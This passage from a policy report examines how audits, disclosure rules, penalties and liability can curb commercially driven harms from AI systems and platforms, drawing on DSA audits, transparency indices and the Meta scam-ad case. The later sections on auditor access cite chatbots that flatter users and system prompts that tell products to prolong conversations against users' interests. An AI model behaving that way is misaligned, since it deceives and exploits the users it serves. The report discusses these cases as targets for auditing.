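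Suppose instead that p + Δ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Preventing the last unit of harm costs the vendor 0.6 and, even with certain detection, saves it only λF. If the penalty scale λF is below 0.6, no audit can eliminate the harm, and a vendor facing certain detection stops at e = λF. The following figures are this report's calculations from Burnat and Davidson's equations and do not appear in their paper.

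| Penalty scale (λF) | Audit term needed to eliminate harm | Possible if detection stops at 1? | Expected harm with certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | No | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.82 | No | 0.5 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No | 0.6 |

A penalty scale of 1 equals the social cost of the harm, so the vendor in the example must expect to pay at least 60% of that cost when caught. This percentage would differ with other parameters. Larger penalties can replace audits more easily than audits can replace penalties. At a scale of about 3.3, the evidence from the required auditability would be enough without audits. Whether real penalties are close to the necessary size is an empirical question, though Meta's staff expected scam-ad revenue to exceed any settlement.

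### What each lever needs in practice

An audit right raises Δ only if auditors can use it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, which Burnat and Davidson treat as an example of independent access. Their earlier study, *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), examined all 19 services the EU had designated under the Act and found that none fully complied with the access rules. Audit-washing also keeps Δ low, because a ceremonial audit adds little to the vendor's real exposure.

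Portability, or making it easier to switch, lowers s. The EU's Data Act already limits what providers of data processing services can charge departing customers, and bans such charges from 12 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Significant New Switching Requirements Due to Take Effect for Data Processing Services*. But a customer that has spent a year adapting its prompts, software and staff to one model must still redo much of that work. Burnat and Davidson expect portability to help most where customers have a lot to lose from harm and good tools for monitoring. They also show that, because portability leads customers to spend more on monitoring, it improves welfare only if the benefit of the extra mitigation exceeds this added expense.

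Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that does not depend on the customer. It adds μρ ÷ kₑ to mitigation, where ρ is the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form and μ is the scale of the resulting sanction. In the high-switching-cost setting, a ρ of 0.2 and a μ of 1 would cut expected harm from 0.37 to about 0.19 (author's calculation). The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. But providers write these reports, so they can keep ρ low by reporting only the incidents they can't hide.

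Liability for outcomes makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, whether or not anyone obtained evidence through the usual channels. This adds λ_O F_O ÷ kₑ to mitigation, where λ_O F_O is the amount the vendor expects to pay for each harm. Unlike audits and portability, it increases mitigation even when the ordinary penalty λF is zero. In the example, an expected payment of 0.6 per harm would be enough to eliminate harm in that case (author's calculation).

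No existing law provides liability in quite this form. The EU's new product liability directive comes close because it covers software. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). They can ask a court for access to the manufacturer's evidence, and if proof is excessively difficult, the court may accept that a defect or causal link is likely. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not money lost to a scam ad.

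### How far the model can be trusted

Burnat and Davidson chose the example's numbers, including the 0.37 and the 0.42, for illustration and did not fit them to data. They propose ways to test the direction of the effects, for instance by comparing sectors that adopt audit requirements at different times. One prediction is that as customers become more locked in, outcomes will worsen while documentation stays the same. Such tests would be difficult because riskier sectors may also attract stricter rules.

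The model also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous the system is. A real vendor usually knows more than its customer or the regulator, and may conceal a high θ as well as a low e.

With only one vendor, competition can't affect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents the AI causes, so they will pay a higher access fee for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if no regulator punishes the provider, an incentive that Burnat and Davidson leave out. The provider may still invest too little, because it captures only part of the value it creates. Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules raise investment, though strict ones can reduce profits enough to drive the provider out of the market.

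*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a different formal model and finds that a weak rule can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the firms adapting an AI model. The original developer knows that those firms must meet the minimum anyway, so it spends less on safety. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Two reasonable models can give different answers about whether a rule helps or harms, which is a good reason not to base policy on either alone.

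Burnat and Davidson's model covers a single period, so it leaves out reputation. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly. If users adopt a product and never check it, an unsafe developer saves the cost of safety and pays only the penalty, so safety is worthwhile for the developer only if the penalty exceeds that cost. Users who check can abandon an unsafe product after the first round, and the developer then loses their business for the remaining rounds. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used AI emerges when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. In their model, repeated dealings add an incentive for safety but do not remove the need for penalties.

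### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

Burnat and Davidson take the strength of independent auditing as given. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask in *Both eyes open* how a government could pay for it when it can't tell good auditors from poor ones. In their model, a poor auditor catches nothing, but a good auditor earns 1 unit less because it spends more on tools and staff. AI companies know which kind of auditor they face. Where good auditing is an effective deterrent, they behave safely only under a good auditor.

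A bounty for every unsafe company caught fails to reward good auditors, because companies behave safely when they face one. A good auditor therefore catches nobody and ends up with −1, while a poor auditor also catches nobody but gets 0. Over time auditors stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor a fixed amount, g, and takes it back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. A good auditor whose clients behave safely keeps the money and earns g − 1. A poor auditor loses the payment and earns 0. Good auditors therefore earn more when g is greater than 1, and at the paper's value of 1.2 they earn 0.2 more. If poor auditors also caught some unsafe companies, the government would have to pay more, because those auditors would sometimes keep the money. Mixing vigilant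 incentives with bounties is risky, because the system broke down when bounties made up 20% of the incentives.

When AI risks are low, auditors in this scheme may slow down development that would have benefited society. The scheme also requires the government to find out for itself when an auditor has missed something, so private auditors can't replace detection by the state. Bova and colleagues regard the two as complements. The payments had a weaker effect in simulations with only 10 AI companies than in the main simulations with 50, and the authors warn that auditing may not be enough to protect society from the risks of large companies' systems.

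## What company documentation records and leaves out

In Burnat and Davidson's model, documentation reduces harm only if it gives other people evidence they can use against the company. Companies often provide little such evidence. They describe policies and tests at length, but include few measurements of harm and very little about how a harm relates to revenue. Some documents have still become useful to regulators, because a company that has recorded a risk can hardly claim later that it was unaware of it.

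### Four documents and their readers

A system card reports tests of a new model. The company's staff run most of these tests, sometimes alongside outside evaluators, and the company decides which results to publish. A reader can repeat a test only if the company also releases the test's code and prompts. Many system cards are voluntary, so a company can leave a topic out.

The EU AI Act's technical file is meant for regulators. The provider of a high-risk system will have to write it before selling the system, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. It covers design, training data, testing, risk management and human oversight. A regulator can demand the file, but an injured user or a journalist has no general right to see it.

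Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms must assess their systemic risks every year. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Each company sends a report on its assessment to the European Commission and publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years, and the Commission can ask for them.

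California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It applies most fully to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with exceptional amounts of computing power. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and governs its own use of them. The developer must also publish transparency reports covering its models' capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments and any outside evaluations. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents.

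| Document | Main readers | Who can check it | If it is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Customers, researchers, journalists | Outsiders, if they can repeat the tests | Bad publicity; possible lawsuits over misleading claims |
| AI Act technical file | Regulators | Regulators; for some systems, an outside assessment body | Fines; regulators can take the system off the market |
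| DSA risk assessment | European Commission, national regulators, the public | The Commission and a yearly outside auditor | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | The public, California officials | State officials; whistleblowers have legal protection | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 leaves the content of the safety rules largely to the companies. A California State Assembly committee called the bill "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design because companies hold much of the relevant expertise and lawmakers need evidence before they can write better rules. But it also calls on California to strengthen the bodies that evaluate AI systems and to ensure that the government receives enough information about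 serious incidents. Until California makes these changes, it will be less able to check companies' claims than to collect them.

SB 53 also focuses narrowly on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most commercially driven harms build up across many users and separate events. A developer could comply with the whole law without mentioning emotional dependency or targeted advertising.

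### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then reply with corrections and new disclosures, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

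The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had made several others stricter. Still, some companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

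Companies disclosed much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong:

| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities, published at release | 12 |
| List of the risks considered | 9 |
| Tests of risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |

Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas published risks could bring lawsuits. They did not test this explanation, but the pattern fits it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

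Companies also disclosed little about what happens after release, when harms such as dependency would appear. On average, they met 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on impact. Even a perfect score would not show whether a harm was commercially driven, because no indicator covers whether the company earns money from behaviour that harms its users.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one.

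In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

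A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not prove that the company broke it, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret, but the Transparency Index later found that 8 of its 13 companies disclosed measures against model theft. The two studies covered different groups of companies, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures prompted by the index. Some companies may therefore have disclosed little earlier because nobody had asked them in enough detail.

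The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated media. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items.

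All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams. To score on this indicator, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The indicator is directly relevant to commercially driven harms because a team without authority can record a problem but not fix it, as happened with Meta's scam ads.

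### What platforms report to the EU

Platforms have a legal duty to assess their risks. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation in The Hague, reviewed three rounds of risk assessment reports, from 2023 to 2025, by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers only risks to fundamental rights, and ECNL judged the reports against its own recommendations. Each report was more than 100 pages long. Their structure improved over the three years, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

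Companies stated many conclusions without giving their reasoning. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" but did not explain how it had judged severity or likelihood. X sorted risks into three tiers without disclosing the thresholds between them. Facebook listed ways its moderation might restrict free expression, but did not report how often this had happened.

The numbers companies gave often did not support their claims. X called its measures against illegal content "robust and proactive", but its only figure was for a label that restricts a post's reach. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X reversed about 1% of the decisions they appealed, which it took to mean roughly 99% accuracy. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, users would have appealed about 200 and X would have reversed about two. This figure does not measure whether the 9,800 labels nobody appealed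 were correct, or how many illegal posts X never labelled. TikTok cited the number of posts it had removed proactively. Without an estimate of how much illegal content there was, a million removals could be nearly all of it or a small fraction.

Companies sometimes published better evidence elsewhere but did not discuss it in their risk assessments. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 complaints (51%). TikTok reinstated posts in about 43% of cases and reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures can be right, because people tend to appeal the decisions most likely to be wrong, and some of those decisions may not have been automated. But a serious assessment of the risk to free expression would have addressed the difference, and ECNL found no such discussion in either company's report.

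The companies wrote little about their own business models. YouTube's discussion of privacy focused on whether third parties could obtain users' data and left out how its own advertising system profiles and targets users. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation*, a review of seven platforms' third-round reports, concluded that no platform had adequately assessed the risks of its monetisation services. ECNL and What To Fix both campaign for stricter platform accountability and chose their own criteria. They read only the public versions of the reports, and the Commission may have seen more.

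Documents from American lawsuits show that some of the missing measurements existed. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU reports with internal documents from US cases over harm to minors. In the EU reports, the companies described safety tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls. The internal documents show they knew that often fewer than 2% of minors used such tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. Meta set a similar limit on the revenue it could lose to action against scam ads.

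Each company had also classed millions of American minors as showing "objectively harmful usage" or "problematic use". Chapman and Steinberg found that such data were largely absent from the EU reports. The internal figures are American, and European ones might differ. People suing the companies made many of the documents public in court filings, and they had reason to choose the most damaging passages. Still, the companies could evidently measure whether a safety tool worked, but their EU reports mostly described the tools without giving the results.

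Regulators have struggled to compensate for this. The 2025 overview of systemic risks by the Commission and national regulators mainly restated what companies and outside groups had already said, according to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025). Regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems. In HIIG's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), scholars urged regulators to examine the companies' assessments critically and use more outside research.

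### The Commission's findings against Meta

The reports became more useful when the Commission investigated one of the risks Meta had repeatedly listed. The Commission opened formal proceedings in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Commission said its investigation showed that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU, exposing users to severe financial losses.

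Part of the case concerns Meta's risk assessments. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the risk was and did not sufficiently examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. People who clicked on scam ads typically reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

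The Commission also considers Meta's countermeasures inadequate. Meta had identified the risk of scam ads, but that risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports, which the Commission takes as evidence that the company failed to learn from experience. It says that Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, often automatically, and that users who recognised a scam lacked adequate tools to report it.

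The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind each advertisement, for instance by verifying advertisers. It also suggests making it easier to report suspected scams in bulk, giving human reviewers better training and resources, and exchanging warning signs with banks and other trusted parties. Future risk assessments should draw on the best available evidence about scammers' methods.

These findings are preliminary, and Meta "firmly" rejected them, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses who rely on its services, and it already uses advertiser verification among other measures. It reported removing 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the previous year. Like TikTok's removal figures, these totals don't measure how much remained.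 Meta could also be making a considerable effort without reducing the risk, if scammers adapt as quickly as it does.

Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. Meanwhile, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine based on that year would be more than $12 billion.

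The case partly supports the argument for documentation. Four reports on the same risk make it difficult for Meta to claim it didn't know about it. The dates also let the Commission compare what Meta knew each year with what it did next. But if the preliminary findings are right, writing the reports, the first of them in 2023, did not lead Meta to fix the problem. The Commission also needed public evidence from outside Meta, the company's answers to formal questions, and complaints that came through regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria. The consumer organisation BEUC, which published *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), had also supplied evidence.

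### Whether companies write less for fear of lawsuits

If a regulator can use a company's description of a risk against the company, its lawyers have a reason to prefer a shorter one. The Transparency Index contains some signs of this. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court, but only four published risk tests at release. Disclosure was especially low for training data, over which several companies face copyright suits. On average, companies met 15% of the indicators on the properties of their data.

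Fear of lawsuits cannot fully explain what companies leave out, though. OpenAI faces many lawsuits, yet it was one of the four companies that published risk tests. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from companies' own choices.

Companies may also publish less without writing less internally. Meta and TikTok kept detailed records of compulsive use and of how few teenagers used their safety tools, because they need these measurements to run their products. They did so even though American courts can order companies to hand over such records. This evidence is biased, because lawsuits and leaks can reveal only what somebody wrote down. A company that deliberately avoided measuring a harm would leave much less for a court to find.

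Leaving information out can also create legal risk. The Commission's case against Meta alleges, among other things, that Meta's assessment was inadequate, so a vaguer report would not necessarily have protected the company. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. These rules preserve what companies have written and discourage lies, but they don't require companies to measure anything new.

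That would require the law to specify the measurements. ECNL wants the Commission to specify which data platforms must disclose, and Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state in advance what evidence would show a company has met them. For example, a platform that lists a screen-time tool as a safeguard could be required to report what share of minors use it and how much their late-night use of the platform falls. Meta and TikTok already collect much of this information, so the main drawback for them would be what readers learned from it.

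## What an audit can test

An auditor could check whether a platform's screen-time tool reduces late-night use, but only if the audit covers that question and the auditor can get the usage data. The company can influence how the auditor settles the criteria and scope, gets access, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion.

The yearly audits under the DSA give a detailed public record of how this works. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the round that platforms are publishing now.

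### The company's influence at each step

The DSA leaves many terms undefined, including "timely", so someone has to set the criteria for an audit. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY mostly copied the text of the law into its Facebook audit and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta not to interpret the law. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. That may be reasonable, but an auditor who accepts this definition is testing whether Meta meets a standard it set for itself.

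The DSA also requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had pointed out that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY did not mention the problem because, according to Holznagel, it had not worked out what an effective choice would require. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed eight platforms' duty to let influencers declare advertising. The auditors understood the duty differently, yet found every platform compliant.

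An AI developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of the best-known product can mislead people about the company if the audit leaves out a riskier system.

In the first DSA audits, auditors declined to assess some of the most important obligations. EY issued disclaimers of opinion, meaning it gave no conclusion, on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG did the same on six for TikTok, because the European Commission was investigating them. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suggests that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. But FTI Consulting, which audited X, did reach conclusions on obligations under investigation, some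 of them negative, so auditors evidently could assess such obligations. The provisions KPMG skipped included TikTok's general duty to protect minors. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet the DSA's safety standards for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

**Access.** DSA auditors have a legal right to all relevant data. Outside evaluators of AI models usually depend on individual contracts, which let the developer influence what the evaluators see and when. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat a company's refusal to give access without a good reason as evidence against it. A company would then gain less from withholding records.

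*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU rules require auditors to justify their sampling methods and sample sizes. However, auditors have to test algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts" after other checks. Holznagel found little sign of broad testing. For one duty, EY reported that it inspected a submission through Facebook's notice form and confirmed that the sender received a receipt. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviewed the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. A company that knows the test in advance can also prepare for it, as Meta did for the Japanese regulators' searches.

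DSA auditors can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, a negative opinion or a disclaimer. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. It interprets the change as better compliance. KPMG carries out some of these audits. The shares of positive, "positive with comments" and negative opinions add up to 100%, so the figures appear to leave out disclaimers. If an auditor replaced a negative opinion with a disclaimer, the figures would improve even if the platform had changed nothing.

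EY, KPMG and Deloitte also said they gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platforms' algorithms. These algorithms decide what users see, and the EU has since acted on one of them, telling TikTok in November 2026 to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

### Techniques from financial auditing

The first DSA auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five ISAE 3000 techniques that come from financial auditing. The examples in the table below are illustrative, and the last column concerns the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

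| Technique | In a company's accounts | For the ban on profiled ads |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection: examine records | Read an invoice | Read the policy and the code that turns off targeting |
| Observation: watch a procedure | Watch staff count stock | Watch staff open a teenager's account and check the setting |
| Inquiry: question informed people | Ask why a payment was late | Ask the advertising team how it identifies minors |
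| Confirmation: ask a third party | Ask the bank for the balance | Ask an advertiser which audiences it can select |
| Re-performance: repeat the procedure independently | Recalculate the interest | Register a test account as a 16-year-old and see which ads appear |

These techniques work well for ledgers. If a company requires two signatures for every payment above €10,000, the rule will work the same way next month unless somebody changes it. An auditor can therefore test a sample of these payments and draw conclusions about the rest.

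A recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees) changes as it learns from new behaviour and as the company experiments with it. It also shows each user something different, so an auditor who checks one teenager's account in March learns little about what another teenager will see in May. Outside confirmation is also weaker than in a financial audit. A bank keeps its own record of a company's balance, but an advertiser can't see why the platform showed an ad to a particular child.

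A platform's explanations of its own algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that the explanations appeared would have concluded that the feature worked.

Audit reports also arrive late. EY finished its second audits of Google on 27 August 2025, and Google published the reports that November, about 17 months after the audited period began in June 2024. ChatGPT is now subject to the same law, so auditors will face these problems in a product that responds differently in every conversation.

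### Three duties on four platforms

*Beyond the Checkbox*, a paper Solarova and colleagues presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, examines how auditors handled these problems in the first round. They read about 180 pages of public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and compared the auditors' methods for assessing three duties that all four platforms share.

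| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, without giving a method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age users gave; Meta showed no ads to declared minors | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of the Commission's investigation |
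| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made the party controlling the data responsible | Tested that TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

These methods test different things. Meta could pass the first test with a setting that is easy to find but has hardly any effect. EY's comparison for YouTube was better because it measured results, but the report did not give the effect's size or duration. For the third duty, none of the methods could show whether a platform reached the same people indirectly, for example by inferring an illness from the videos someone watched.

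The second duty affects Meta's revenue, because Meta gives up advertising income from every user it treats as a minor. An auditor who accepts users' stated ages misses the teenagers who claim to be adults and see ads. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, self-declared age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can use them as a benchmark.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. If this pattern is general, audited companies benefit from vagueness. However, KPMG wrote only one of the four reports, so the difference may reflect one firm's habits. The researchers saw neither the confidential annexes nor the tests, and auditors may have done more than they published.

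### Testing with simulated accounts

Solarova and colleagues propose adding algorithmic audits, in which simulated users interact with the live product and the auditor records its responses. They still want conventional audits for matters such as security and internal governance. Their example tests whether minors receive profiled ads:

1. Create two groups of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14–17 and the other 18–25.
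2. Give each account an interest, such as gaming, and build a history by searching for and watching videos about it.
3. Let the accounts use the platform for up to an hour a day, for example over 20 days, and record the ads.
4. Compare how many ads match the accounts' interests in each group.

The auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless minors receive significantly fewer matching ads than adults. With a small test, the auditor may miss a real difference and wrongly find against a platform that obeys the law. A platform that profiles minors half as much as adults might also pass, although the DSA bans the practice entirely.

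Some of the same researchers ran a version of this audit on TikTok in December 2025, with an improved comparison. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) analysed three pairs of accounts in Germany, each with one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, covering interests in beauty, fitness and gaming. Over ten days TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model's classification of ad type about 90% of the time.

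The researchers measured profiling by comparing each account with others of the same age group but different interests. The minor interested in beauty saw 148 promotional posts by influencers and brands, 136 of them (92%) about beauty. The other two minors saw 89 such posts, five (6%) about beauty. The difference of 86 percentage points is the profiling effect. For ads that TikTok was paid to show, the effect among adults was 10 to 16 points.

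An audit's result depends heavily on its criterion. Under the DSA, something is an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. TikTok did well under this definition, showing 301 such ads to the adult's fitness account and none to the minor's. But of the 265 ads of all kinds that the three minors saw, 237 were influencer or brand posts outside the definition, and most of these carried no label. On the same data, an auditor could pass TikTok under the DSA but fail it on whether it targets children with commercial content.

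The minors saw only 28 paid ads between them, too few to establish that TikTok complies. The effect for influencer posts may come from the ordinary recommender, because the accounts liked every video that matched their interest and TikTok then showed them more such videos. Effects for adults were similar, at 60 to 87 points. The experiment shows that minors received commercial content closely matched to their interests, but not that TikTok singled them out or was motivated by revenue.

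Simulated users are also simpler than real ones. Each had one interest and a new account. The researchers dropped a fourth topic, politics, because their model classified it poorly. Platforms can ban such accounts, and a platform that recognised them could show them cleaner results. Earlier audits of this kind have been hard to replicate, partly because platforms change often.

### What each level of access can reveal

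Auditors can use simulated accounts without the company's cooperation, but these reveal only what the product does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why auditors need more access, and later work has built on its categories.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | A commercial question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the chatbot flatter users? |
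| Grey-box | Some internal signals; in some definitions, logs and hidden instructions | Did the company tell the chatbot to prolong conversations? |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal activity | Does the model register opinions that it could flatter? |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Did the company know about the flattery, and how did it respond? |

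Casper and colleagues use sycophancy as an example. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations, but an untested one might still produce flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can check the model's internal activity for information about the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way.

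Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean partial access to a model's inner workings, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the system around the model, including logs, records of the tools it used and the system prompt (the hidden instructions that steer it). An auditor interested in commercial harm would often learn more from this surrounding system than from the model's weights. In *AISPA* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues examined 3,249 instructions in the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and judged that about 40% of the products had at least one that worked against users' interests. One read, "I never close a conversation with my answer." An auditor who finds such an instruction can tell that somebody chose to prolong conversations, but not whether they did so for revenue.

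Even white-box access to a model does not reveal why a company released it or left a flaw unfixed. Suppose a company tests a less flattering chatbot, finds that daily use falls by 3% and cancels the change. An outsider can show that the product flatters users, and logs may show that they stay longer. But only the experiment's results and the messages about it can show that the company rejected the fix because it reduced use. Similarly, users noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days, but it took interviews and OpenAI's own account to explain why the company released it.

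Casper and colleagues argue that internal records can show why developers made certain choices and how they responded to test results. However, their list of useful records covers technical and safety material but leaves out the revenue forecasts and product experiments that could reveal a commercial motive.

Outside testing is necessary even with full access to records, because a company may have approved a fix that never reached users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

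What an audit can test also depends on how much time evaluators have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and the time available. It proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Evaluators often get only days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would let evaluators design and repeat their own tests, but it could also delay a release, so developers have a commercial reason to keep evaluations short.

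### Four levels of assurance

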